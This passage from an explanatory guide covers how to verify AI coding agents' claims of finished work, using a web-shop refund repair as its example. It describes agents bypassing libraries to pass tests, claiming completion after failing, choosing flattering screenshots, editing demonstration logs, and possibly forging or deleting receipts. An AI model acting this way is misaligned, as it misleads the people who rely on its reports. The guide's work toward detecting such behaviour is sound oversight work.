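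Stricter instructions helped Claude more than GPT-5.5. In half of the runs with tests, the prompt described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude always used its library under that prompt, but bypassed part of it in two of three runs under a looser one. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library under both prompts, in every run where it used the tests. The experiment covered one task and 18 runs, so it shows that agents can bypass their libraries when given genuine tests, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

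The web-shop owner can use this method by making the repaired rounding function return zero in a spare copy of the code and running the 214 tests again. If they all still pass, none of them depends on that function, so the earlier pass is not evidence that the repair works. This check takes one small edit and one more test run, and it doesn't require judging what the agent intended.

### Passing code that reviewers still reject

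Even when the tests are good and reach the right code, a project's maintainers may refuse a change that passes them. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time.

METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed all the tests. None was ready for the project to accept. They estimated that the four that passed needed another 26 minutes of work on average, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar errors. One had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR calls its time estimates very rough, and an average of four submissions would be unreliable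 even if the estimates were exact.

METR's 2026 study is larger and used maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each change. The models' test scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the rates at which maintainers would have accepted their work. The maintainers would have refused about half of the changes that passed the tests.

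These figures already allow for disagreement among reviewers. METR also showed the maintainers human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score for the AI changes. Without that adjustment, the gap is about 35 points. The 68% rate also shows that a maintainer who refuses a change hasn't necessarily found a fault in it.

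The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a change after comments. Some rejections were only about style, which matters more in a project with hundreds of contributors than in a small web shop. Others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, which would matter anywhere. The owner can therefore take a passing CI run as good evidence that the code does what the tests check, but someone still has to read the change before relying on it.

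### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

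One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name appears nowhere in the description. An agent that fixed the bug using a function with a different name would fail. In another problem, the original developers had fixed three bugs at once. The tests checked all three, but the description included only one.

OpenAI selected problems that were hard for its model, so flawed tests were probably more common among them than in the full set. If the other 362 problems all had sound tests, about 16% of the whole benchmark would have flawed tests.

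OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found similar flaws in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. Some tests were too weak rather than too strict, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

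METR's maintainers found much less evidence that tests were too strict. They read 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests for 27 SWE-bench Verified problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI and METR checked different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject some correct solution, on problems that a model kept failing. METR asked whether a particular change was good, and a change that fails a flawed test can have real faults too.

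If one of the shop's 214 tests fails, the owner should read what it requires before blaming the repair. The expected amount in an old refund test may be a cent off because whoever wrote the test copied the figure from the faulty software. A correct repair would then fail that test, and the agent would be right to propose a new figure. The owner should recalculate the amount from the original order before accepting the new figure.

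## Logs, screenshots and recordings made in the agent's workspace

The web-shop agent attached a screenshot to its claim that the refunds page shows the correct totals. It could also have attached a log of the test run or a video of a refund going through. Files like these count as agent-asserted evidence if they come from the workspace, because the agent can write anything there. This holds even though they look machine-made and usually are.

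### What each kind of file can show

You can't tell from a log's format whether a program or the agent wrote it, because language models can imitate almost any program's output, including plausible times and durations. A screenshot is harder to fake, but the agent may have changed the page, or the data behind it, beforehand.

| Artifact | What it shows if authentic | How else it could have come about | Outside trace that would settle the doubt |
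|---|---|---|---|
| Log file | What a program printed during one run | The agent, or a script it started, wrote or edited the file | The harness's copy of the tool result, or a CI run |
| Terminal output pasted into the report | Part of what a command printed | The model retyped the text and shortened, altered or invented it | The same command in the harness's copy of the transcript |
| Screenshot | What one page displayed at one moment | The agent supplied another image, or changed the page first | The same page in the owner's browser, and the system that holds the data |
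| Video | A series of clicks and pages on one copy of the software | The agent prepared the data or the software for the recording | The same steps on a copy that the agent didn't prepare |
| Coverage report | Which lines of code ran during the tests | The agent edited the report, or the settings that decide what it counts | A coverage run in CI, with settings the agent can't change |

Even authentic coverage reports are easy to overrate. The tests could run every line of the shop's rounding function without checking the result against the right amount, and the report would then show 100% coverage for a function that still loses a cent.

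Agents probably forge files less often than they make false statements, since the agents in the earlier studies mostly left intact the records that contradicted what they said. The owner can usually rule out a forgery by finding the command that produced the file in the harness's transcript.

### A document built from real output

*Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (Simon Willison, 2026) describes a tool meant to make invented output less likely. Willison, a software developer who does much of his programming through agents, wanted them to demonstrate their work to him with fewer opportunities to cheat.

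Showboat is a small command-line program that the agent runs while it works. It builds a document one entry at a time:

1. `init` creates the document with a title and the time.
2. `note` adds a comment that the agent writes.
3. `exec` takes a command from the agent, runs it, and adds both the command and its output to the document.
4. `image` copies a picture into the document's folder and displays it in the document. Willison's other tool, Rodney, lets an agent control a Chrome browser and take the screenshots.

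The agent writes the notes and chooses the commands, but Showboat's `exec` records the output. Willison explains in *Agentic manual testing* that this should discourage an agent from writing in the result it had hoped for.

An agent can bypass Showboat by editing its document directly, because the document is an ordinary Markdown text file. Willison has seen agents do this and filed an issue about it in the project's tracker. After such an edit, the output in the document may differ from what the command printed. The documentation for version 0.6.1, on PyPI's *Showboat* page, lists no command that locks or signs the document.

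### What re-running the document repairs

Showboat's `verify` command runs every code block again and compares the new output with the recorded output. If anything differs, it prints the differences and ends with a non-zero exit status. Willison wrote at the launch that he wasn't entirely convinced by this command's design. It deals with some problems much better than others:

| Problem in the document | What `verify` does |
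|---|---|
| The agent typed in an output that the command never printed | Reports a difference, if the command now prints something else |
| The agent wrote a false note | Nothing, because it compares only the output of code |
| A screenshot shows something other than the note beside it describes | Nothing, because it skips images |
| The command doesn't test the feature | Finds the same irrelevant output again |
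| The agent removed a failed attempt | Nothing, because the attempt is no longer in the document |
| An honest output includes the time of day | Reports a difference, although nothing is wrong |

Another weakness is that the document omits the command's exit status, which `exec` passes to the agent. It contains only the code and the printed output. In PyPI's own example, a command prints "hello" and then stops with status 1, which signals an error. Someone who reads only the output would see "hello" and no sign that anything went wrong.

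Running a document again can also do harm. If the web-shop agent had demonstrated its work with the command that sends the refunds, `verify` would run that command again and could pay all 40 customers twice. Showboat's `extract` command lists the commands needed to rebuild the document, without the recorded outputs. The owner should first read this list and remove any command that changes something, and can then run the rest on a clean copy of the code, as with the tests in the previous section.

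Showboat 0.6.0 added an option to send each entry to a web address set by the user as the agent creates it. Willison built this to watch a document grow while the agent was still working, but it also gives more protection against editing. If the agent later edits the file, the copy already sent doesn't change, so comparing the two would expose the edit.

The feature also sends a message when the agent uses `pop`, the command that removes the latest entry. A server that stored every message would therefore still have the failed attempt that the agent removed. But the server's address, along with any password in it, is in the agent's own environment, so the agent could send entries of its own. Gaps in the copy don't prove anything, because Showboat keeps working if a message fails to arrive. Signed records, covered in the next section, address the first of these weaknesses.

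### What a video adds

*Have your agent record video demos of its work with shot-scraper video* (Willison, 2026) introduced a tool that records an agent's work on a website. The agent writes a storyboard, a file that lists which pages to open, what to click and type, and what to wait for. The tool follows these steps in a real browser and records the screen.

His example shows a new feature of Datasette, his software for publishing data, that lets users paste in several rows at once. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex Desktop, wrote the whole storyboard. In the recording, someone appears to paste three rows, preview them and save them. The storyboard waits for the page to display "3 rows inserted" before it continues.

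Unlike a screenshot, a video shows how the page reached its final state, so an error message halfway through is harder to miss. The video's storyboard is also short enough to read, and anyone can rerun it.

The storyboard also shows how much of a video the agent controls. Following Willison's instructions, the agent used a demonstration database it had created, and it chose the three rows itself. It also included a script that replaced the browser's clipboard with a stand-in, probably for an innocent reason, since a browser under automatic control may not have access to the real one. When the page displays "Copied", the text has gone to the stand-in, so the video is not evidence that copying works in an ordinary browser. Someone who saw only the video could not tell that the clipboard had been replaced.

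A similar video of the web shop could show a successful refund on a demonstration database. This would be useful evidence that the new code can handle a refund, but not that the 40 real refunds went out.

### Which parts the harness makes and which the model makes

Several products now give the user evidence along with the agent's report. OpenAI's Codex cites terminal logs and test output, and Google's Antigravity supplies screenshots and browser recordings. In each case, software captures the raw material, but the model decides what to capture or point to:

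| What the user receives | What the harness or a tool produces | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's citations | The log of the command | The claim, and the choice of lines to cite |
| Antigravity's screenshots and recordings | The images | The route through the site |
| A Showboat document | The output and the copied images | The notes, the commands and any direct edits |
| A shot-scraper video | The recording | The storyboard, including any data or scripts in it |

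A citation to a log is only useful if someone checks it, because an agent can cite an authentic log and still describe it wrongly. The agent described earlier did this when it turned "Checked 236 files" into "All clean". The owner should open the log and also read the lines before and after the cited ones, where a skipped test or a warning may appear.

A log is at rank 3 in the earlier ranking if it is stored on the product's own servers and at rank 5 if it is in the agent's checkout of the code, though the two may look identical on the owner's screen.

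### Having the evidence and reading it

An agent can have good evidence that it has failed and still report success. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, Claude Code (using Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (using GPT-6 Astra), control of simulated robot arms for 30 tasks, such as building a chain of dominoes or inserting a graphics card. The agents used 13 interfaces, each with different commands for moving the robot. A separate program checked the recorded positions of the objects to decide whether each attempt had succeeded, and the agents never saw its decisions.

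Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts and Codex in 70.9%. If each agent made one attempt per task and interface, or 390 in all, the published percentages correspond to 96 false claims in 117 failures for Claude Code and 78 in 110 for Codex. They also imply that every successful attempt ended with a claim. This gives the likelihood ratio of a claim directly:

Claude Code: 1 / 0.821 = 1.2

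Codex: 1 / 0.709 = 1.4

If the probability of success is 75% beforehand, the claim raises it to only 79% for Claude Code and 81% for Codex.

The camera images available to the agents often showed that they had failed. The harness sent the latest images after every reply that moved an arm. Bai and colleagues gave the last of these images to a new session of GPT-6 Astra and asked it to judge whether the task had succeeded. It also received the task's instructions and hint, but no account from the agent. It recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's.

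In one attempt, Codex had to stand dominoes in a row so that they would topple towards a bell. It reported in its closing message that it had placed four upright dominoes and that "one blue domino fell during handling", but it still declared the task complete. The judge looked at the same scene and pointed out that, with a domino lying flat, no continuous chain reached the bell.

The judge and Codex use the same underlying model, so weakness in reading images can't fully explain Codex's mistakes. One difference is that the judge had only one question to answer and no plan to finish. The comparison with Claude Code is less clear, because the judge was a different model and may be better at reading images. Both agents also usually claimed completion without a further observation, Claude Code in 69.7% of its claims and Codex in 92.1%.

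These results cover only 23 of the 30 tasks. The researchers left out six, such as playing a tune, where the final images don't clearly show the outcome and the judge rejected many real successes. They also left out folding a T-shirt, which neither agent managed in this part of the study. On the remaining tasks, the judge accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. A pass from the judge therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 for Claude Code and 5.2 for Codex, well above that of the agent's claim. These ratios would probably be lower if the six tasks with unclear images were included.

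Bai and colleagues also tested whether feedback on each movement would help, by adding automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. In one version, the robot also retried failed actions. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of completion fell from 87.5% with no checks to 81.2% with checks and 75.0% with retries. But each version had only 60 attempts, and the number of false claims was 14, 13 and 15, respectively. The share fell mainly because the version with retries failed more often. The researchers call for checks of the whole task, because a robot can grasp and place every domino correctly and still leave gaps too wide for the chain to work.

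An owner who accepts the work without opening the log the agent attached has learned only that the agent attached something. To check a web page, the owner could give a model in a new session the original request and the final screenshot, without the agent's account of its work. The screenshot should come from the harness, as it did in *RUIBench*, because even a careful judge can be misled by one that the agent chose.

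### A true picture of the one page that works

Suppose five pages of the web shop display refund amounts. The agent checks all five, finds that four are wrong, and sends the owner a screenshot of the fifth. The screenshot is accurate, but it misleads the owner about the repair.

A simple calculation shows how much this kind of selection matters. Assume, with invented numbers, that a good repair makes all five pages correct. After a bad repair, each page has a 50% chance of looking correct, independently of the others. The value of seeing a correct page then depends on who chose it:

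| What the owner sees | Chance of seeing it after a bad repair | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One correct page, which the owner picked at random | 0.5 | 2 |
| One correct page, which the agent picked after looking at all five | 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Five correct pages | 0.5⁵ = 0.03 | 32 |

The screenshot in the first two rows could be the same file, but it is almost worthless as evidence in the second because an agent that can choose among five pages will nearly always find one that looks right. In a real shop, the pages probably share code and tend to be right or wrong together, so the differences would be smaller.

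An agent can choose which evidence to show without meaning to deceive. Showboat includes `pop` so that an agent can remove a command that produced an error, and a document without typing mistakes is easier to read. But `pop` can also remove a failed test that the owner would want to see. An agent may also send the page it worked on last just because that page is still open.

The owner can limit selection by naming the pages before the agent starts, or by choosing them afterwards without consulting the agent. If there are only a few pages, the owner can ask for all of them. The owner can also ask how many attempts the agent made and compare the answer with the harness's transcript, which still contains the failed attempts.

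### Replacing the screenshot with the owner's own view

Willison built Showboat to save himself manual checking, and after using it often he is convinced that it's useful. He still likes to see a feature working for himself before he releases it. For a single web page, that takes about as much effort as studying the agent's screenshot.

Once the site is running the repaired version, the web-shop owner can open the refunds page in their own browser from a saved bookmark. They can then check a refund that used to be a cent off, and one the agent didn't mention, against the original orders.

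The page's total should also match the payment provider's list, which the owner will already have open from checking the 40 refunds. If the shop's agents change the page often, the owner can write a short storyboard of these steps, keep it where the agents can't edit it, and run it after each job.

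## Signed records of what the agent ran

Even a log on an outside server can contain entries that the agent invented. To make these detectable, the harness can sign every record with a key that the agent can't reach. The web-shop agent could still write that it sent a refund, but it couldn't produce a signed record of one.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or a piece of text. A common method, SHA-256, turns any input into 64 characters (digits and the letters a to f). The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. The hash of the word hello begins with 2cf24dba, but adding quotation marks around the word changes the beginning to 5aa762ae. An owner who keeps the hash of a test log can therefore detect if even one character is later changed.

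Anyone who changes the log can also compute the new hash, so a hash doesn't show who made it. HMAC, a keyed signature, mixes a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can get the right result. The reader checks the signature by repeating the calculation with the same key, so anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one.

A public-key signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check signatures but not make them. The web shop's harness could sign its records with Ed25519, a widely used public-key method, and give the public key to the owner, an accountant or a customer.

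In a hash chain, every record includes the hash of the record before it. If someone changes record 12, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 13. Deleting or moving record 12 also breaks the match. A person who controls the whole file could rebuild the chain from record 12 on, but a signature on each record prevents this unless the person also has the signing key.

### A receipt for one refund

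A receipt is a signed record of one tool call. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system whose harness makes a receipt for every call. For one refund in the web shop, it would work like this:

1. The model asks for a refund of 23.90 euros on order 1048.
2. The harness sends the request to the payment provider and gets a reply.
3. The harness hashes the request and the reply, and signs the receipt with an HMAC key that it never shows to the model.
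4. It stores the receipt, then gives the model the reply and the receipt's identifier.
5. The model cites the identifier when it reports the refund.

The receipt would contain these fields (the values are invented):

| Field | Content for this refund | Does the signature cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique string | Yes |
| Tool name | `create_refund` | Yes |
| Input hash | SHA-256 of the request | Yes |
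| Output hash | SHA-256 of the provider's full reply | Yes |
| Result count | 1 | No |
| Facts | Order 1048, 23.90 euros, accepted | No |
| Time | The date and time, to the millisecond | Yes |
| Duration | 412 milliseconds | No |

The last column follows Basu's printed formula. Basu also writes that a changed result count would invalidate the signature, but the formula leaves the count out. Under the formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the amount in the facts field without invalidating the signature. Only a comparison with the original reply would expose the change, so a harness should sign every field.

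Suppose the agent sent 37 refunds but reported 40, inventing identifiers for the other three. The harness looks up all 40, finds no receipt for three and flags those claims. The model can't forge the missing receipts because it has no signing key. It could cite a genuine receipt twice, but the order number in the receipt wouldn't match the second claim. The harness can also list calls that the report doesn't mention, such as a refund on an order that wasn't among the 40.

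This protection depends on where the harness keeps the key. Basu assumes the model has no access to it. But the web-shop agent has a command shell, so it may be able to read the key if it is stored in a file on the same machine.

### How well receipts caught planted errors

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third of the responses were correct. The others contained planted errors of six types:

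| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a name or price | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| The model's inference, presented as the tool's result | 82.3% |
| A web source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system also flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative in the test was a classifier that used features of the response, such as how many claims it contained. This classifier caught 68% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct responses.

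Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common, so the rates in the table average about 87%. At that rate, an unflagged response has a likelihood ratio of about 0.96 / 0.13, or 7.4. It is also unclear why 5.8% of the invented calls went undetected, since looking up an identifier should show whether it exists. Basu planted the errors by altering correct responses, so the rates may not apply to the subtler errors of real agents. The lookup is simple and hard to get around, which is a better reason to use receipts than these percentages.

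### Who holds the key

In Basu's design the harness holds the key. Other designs give it to someone else, which changes who could forge a record.

xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, proposes a format in which the agent signs its own record. The record identifies the agent and the tool, contains hashes of the input and output, and has a field for whether the call succeeded. That field is true if the call met the agent's own criterion for success. The signature therefore shows which agent made the claim, but it doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true.

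*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) adds a step to the harnesses of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Before each tool call runs, CATP checks it against the owner's rules and writes the decision to a hash-chained log. If it can't write the record, it blocks the call. It can later issue a signed receipt for any decision in the log. On Zhou's test machine, the check and the record added about 85 milliseconds to a call, which the owner would hardly notice over 40 refunds.

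*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a format called Acta, in which the signing key is held by a proxy, a separate program that passes messages between the agent and its tools. The proxy decides whether to allow each call and signs the decision. Keeping the key in a separate program makes it harder for the agent to reach, but the person who runs the agent often runs the proxy too. Farley warns that a receipt marked "allow" shows only that the proxy permitted the call. The tool may never have run, so he recommends a separate receipt for the result.

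Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the server that provides the tool hold the signing key. Under his protocol, Sello, the payment provider would sign a record of the request it received and the reply it sent. It would encrypt the record so that only the owner could read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the person running it would have a key that could produce such a record.

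For the 40 refunds, a signed receipt from the provider would be the best of these. The signature would also make replies that arrive through the agent more trustworthy, because the agent couldn't change them undetected. It could still choose which replies to forward.

Signed receipts work only if tool providers take part, and Figuera reports that Sello had no adoption in 2026. Making a receipt took less than half a millisecond in his tests, not counting the time to send it to the log, so computing power isn't the obstacle. Some payment providers, including Stripe, already sign the notifications they send to shops. But Stripe uses HMAC, so the shop needs the secret signing key to check them. An agent that repairs the shop's payment code may be able to read that key and forge a notification.

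In xkumakichi's format, the party that gave the agent the job can also sign the record. Before signing, that party should at least confirm that it delegated this call and recompute the hash of the input. A second signature added without any checks only identifies the signer. The two signatures also aren't independent evidence if one person controls both keys.

For a refund in the web shop, the choices compare as follows:

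| Who signs | What the record would show | Who could forge it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent claims that the call succeeded | The agent |
| The harness, in Basu's design | The harness sent this request and got this reply | Whoever runs the harness, or an agent that finds the key |
| A proxy | The proxy allowed the request | Whoever runs the proxy |
| The payment provider | The provider received this request and sent this reply | The provider |
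| The agent and the party that delegated the job | Both accept the same record | The two together, or one person with both keys |

Acta and XAIP are both individual Internet-Drafts, not adopted standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after at most six months unless their authors renew them. Farley lists eleven programs that work with Acta receipts, but his own organisations make eight of them. The other three, from Microsoft, Amazon and the Sigstore project, don't sign Acta receipts, so there is little sign yet that anyone else has adopted the format.

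### Tracing a released file to its source

Receipts cover the agent's tool calls. The web shop also has to deploy the repaired code, usually as a package that a build service has built from the source code. A CI run can show that one version passed its tests, but the owner also needs to know that the package on the shop's server was built from that version. A record of this is called build provenance. Software companies began using it to detect tampering before they had coding agents.

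Build provenance commonly uses a format called in-toto, which defines a statement with three main parts. For the web shop, they might contain:

- **Subject:** the package's name and its SHA-256 hash.
- **Predicate type:** a label showing that this is a statement about a build.
- **Predicate:** the address of the source repository, the exact version of the code, the build instructions, and the build service that ran them.

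A hosted build service can sign this statement itself. GitHub Actions, for example, can produce one for a package it builds, and GitHub provides a command that checks it. The owner's check would have these steps:

1. Hash the package on the shop's server and find that hash in the statement's subject.
2. Check the signature, using a key or certificate that didn't come with the package.
3. Confirm that the statement names the expected build service.
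4. Compare the source version in the statement with the version that someone reviewed and tested.

The first step fails if the agent swapped the package after the build, and the last step fails if the agent had the service build a different version.

How much the statement is worth depends on how well the build service protects the process. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification that grades this protection. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

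| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how someone built the package | Mistakes |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build service | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | A build service with stronger protection | Tampering during the build |

The step from L2 to L3 matters for coding agents because an agent that can edit the build instructions can run its own commands during the build. At L3, those commands must not be able to reach the key that signs the record. Farley suggests that a chain of Acta receipts can serve as provenance at L1 or L2 when an agent builds software. However, receipts from a proxy on the owner's computer seem to fall short of L2, which requires a hosted build service.

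Even L3 provenance can't show that the code is good. If the agent's repair still rounds refunds to the wrong cent, the build service will package the faulty code and sign an accurate record of the build. Version 1.0 of the SLSA specification dropped source code to focus on builds, and version 1.2 restored it as a separate track.

### Attestation by hardware

A harness's signature is only as trustworthy as the machine the harness runs on. Zhou's receipts, for example, depend on the operating system, the agent software and the signing key. If someone replaces the harness with a program that writes false records, the signatures will still be valid.

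Hardware attestation can expose such a replacement. Some processors contain a private key that never leaves the chip. When the harness starts in a protected part of the processor, the processor hashes the harness's code and signs the hash with this key. The owner compares this hash with that of the version they approved.

This needs suitable hardware, and someone must approve a new hash after every update. The owner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors. For a web shop with 40 refunds, this setup is hard to justify when the owner can open the provider's list instead.

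Zero-knowledge proofs can show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, but they require even more computation. Basu reports that one such system needs minutes for each query. The proofs also don't show whether the output is true, because a model can run exactly as designed and still write that it sent 40 refunds when it sent 37.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the record was signed with a particular key and hasn't been altered since, but not that its content is true. If the provider replies "accepted" to a refund that later fails, the harness signs an accurate copy of a misleading reply. Wirecard's auditors similarly received false letters that really did come from the trustee.

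A signed receipt also doesn't prove that the call was correct. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, the receipt is still valid, so the owner has to check the recipient against the saved list of orders.

The record may also fail to match what the agent asked for. CATP converts each request into a standard form before hashing it, and Zhou found that the converter for Codex could lose information. Zhou gave it two versions of a command, one with the text "a b" as a single item and the other with "a" and "b" as separate items. The converter joined the items with spaces, so both requests ended up with the same text and the same hash, even though one command printed "a b" and the other "ab" when run directly. Zhou used artificial requests and did not show that an agent could exploit this in practice.

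Checking the signature alone can also miss contradictions. Zhou tested CATP's checking program on 13 cases with valid signatures, most of which it should have rejected. It wrongly accepted five receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to. In one, the receipt and the log recorded different decisions. Zhou then made the program compare every copied field with the log, and it got all 13 cases right.

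Finally, a signature can't show that the private key was kept secret. Anyone who steals that key can sign false records that pass every check. Farley's draft also forbids checkers from trusting a public key just because it arrives inside the receipt, since a forger could sign with a new private key and include the matching public key. The owner should get the public key separately, for example from the provider's website.

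A thief can also put an earlier date on a forged record, so Figuera's protocol uses the time the public log accepted the record instead. Once the provider cancels a stolen key, checkers reject any record signed with it that the log accepted after the cancellation. Forgeries logged before the cancellation still pass.

### How to notice a missing record

Someone can delete receipts from a set without invalidating the signatures on the rest. Suppose the harness made 112 tool calls for the web shop and included a sequence number in the signed part of each receipt. If the owner receives 111 receipts and number 57 is missing, the owner can see the gap. A hash chain would also expose it, because receipt 58 would contain the hash of receipt 57.

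Neither method detects the removal of the last five receipts, because receipts 1 to 107 still have no gaps and every link between them is intact. Farley considers this the most important omission to guard against, because the receipt an operator would like to hide is usually the most recent. His format has an optional chain but no sequence numbers, and xkumakichi's has neither.

To detect whether receipts are missing from the end of the record, the owner needs the total number of receipts and the hash of the last one, stored where the person running the harness can't change them. The harness could send both to an outside log at regular intervals and again when the agent stops.

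Zhou tested this with a chain of 600 entries and separately kept checkpoints taken at entries 200 and 400. When Zhou cut the chain to 350 entries, it still passed CATP's own check, but the checkpoint at 400 exposed the loss. When Zhou deleted only the last 50 entries, the remaining 550 passed every check because no checkpoint covered the entries after 400. For the web shop, the checkpoint taken when the agent stops is therefore the most important, and the owner should treat a job without one as incomplete.

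An outside log can prove that it contains a particular receipt, but Figuera points out that this doesn't prove it has returned every receipt the owner asked for. If it returns 10 out of 20, all 10 will pass their checks. The owner can avoid this by downloading the whole log and searching it locally. Sending each receipt to several independent logs also helps, because a receipt would be missed only if every log omitted it.

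Even a complete log leaves out calls that the harness didn't record. The web-shop agent could write a script that sends any number of refunds through the payment provider, then run it with one shell command. The harness would sign a single receipt, for the shell command. The owner can look for unrecorded refunds by comparing the provider's records with the receipts. If the provider lists 41 new refunds and the receipts account for 40, somebody sent one by another route.

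## Matching each claim in the report to the record

A signed receipt shows that a tool call happened, but the agent still decides which claim to attach it to, so a genuine receipt can appear beside a claim it doesn't support. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted the reason for an error to appear in the text of a card on a web page instead of in a pop-up. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page, then reported that the reason would appear in the card. A signed receipt for that edit would have been genuine, even though the card hadn't changed.

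### From a sentence to a label

The owner, or a model working for the owner, can look for such mismatches in five steps, using the harness's copy of the transcript and any outside records:

1. Split the report into single claims. "I fixed the bug and all tests pass" contains two, and one can be true without the other. Set judgements aside.
2. Find the recorded event that comes closest to establishing each claim, and note where it is.
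3. Check that the event concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim.
4. Compare the breadth of the claim with what the event establishes.
5. Label the claim. It is supported if the event establishes all of it, contradicted if the record shows otherwise, and unsupported if the record does neither.

For claims about code, a program can do part of step 2. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) checked ten claimed fixes from one live system by searching for the code each claim named and the place that should call it. Four claims failed, two of them because the agent had misidentified where the fix was. Ten claims are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably, but the search takes little effort.

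The easiest part of step 3 is often checking which version the agent tested. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, accepts the claim "verified" only if a relevant check ran after the agent's last change to the source code. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

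The conditions a claim depends on are harder to check. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' collection raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The agent had made the edit, but the search page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.

Step 4 catches claims that are too broad. One agent changed a form, ran a build that passed, and reported "All changes are in place". But the same page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still worked the old way.

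A claim labeled "unsupported" may still be true. Yang and colleagues don't call a claim unfaithful just because nobody ran a test. The web-shop owner can be stricter when deciding whether to accept the work, because missing evidence is reason enough to look further when 40 payments are involved.

### The web-shop report, claim by claim

Suppose the owner finds these events in the records (the details are invented):

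| Claim | Closest recorded event | What the event establishes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fixed the rounding bug | The agent edited the rounding function and recalculated one affected refund correctly | The new code is right for that refund | Unsupported: too broad |
| All 214 tests pass | A run with 214 passes, followed by another edit to the refund code | An earlier version passed | Unsupported: wrong version |
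| 40 refunds went out | 40 requests to the provider, which accepted 37 and rejected 3 | The provider accepted 37 refunds | Contradicted |
| The refunds page shows the correct totals | The agent's browser opened the page on a test copy of the shop | The test copy showed those totals | Unsupported: wrong object |
| A card-network rule allows refunds this late | The agent opened a page on the network's site | The page exists | None until someone reads the rule |
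| It read every complaint about refunds | Tool results with the full text of all 130 complaints in the complaints system | The text reached the model | Supported |
| The shop should change its refund policy | None | Nothing | None: a judgement |

Every event in the table is genuine, but only one claim is supported. The owner can also use the labels to decide what to do next, such as running the tests again on the final version and finding out why the provider rejected three refunds.

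### Binding a claim to its evidence

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, describe a receipt for a single claim. It binds four things together:

- The claim. The receipt records where the claim stands in the agent's answer, and a hash of its wording. A checking program cuts out the text at that position and compares it.
- The source span, which is the passage the agent cites. The receipt contains its document, its start and end positions, an exact quotation and a hash.
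- The execution history. A hash covers the ordered list of recorded events up to and including the answer.
- The source version. The receipt identifies the version of the document that the agent saw, and whether it had permission to see it.

Another hash covers the whole combination. This hash no longer matches if someone moves the receipt to a different claim or replaces the passage with one from an older version.

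The researchers tested this with 1,280 substitutions, 128 each of ten kinds, such as pairing a claim with evidence from elsewhere or swapping the receipts of two runs. The program detected 1,275 of them (99.6%) and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. When the researchers stored citations and an execution log separately, linked only by a shared run number, 22.7% of swapped claims were detected, compared with 99.2% with the joint receipt.

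### What 1,275 out of 1,280 doesn't measure

Hu and colleagues separate integrity from support so that nobody takes a well-formed receipt as proof of the claim. Integrity means that the claim, passage, history and version are the ones the run recorded, in their original combination, while support means that the passage backs up the claim. The 1,275 detections measure only integrity.

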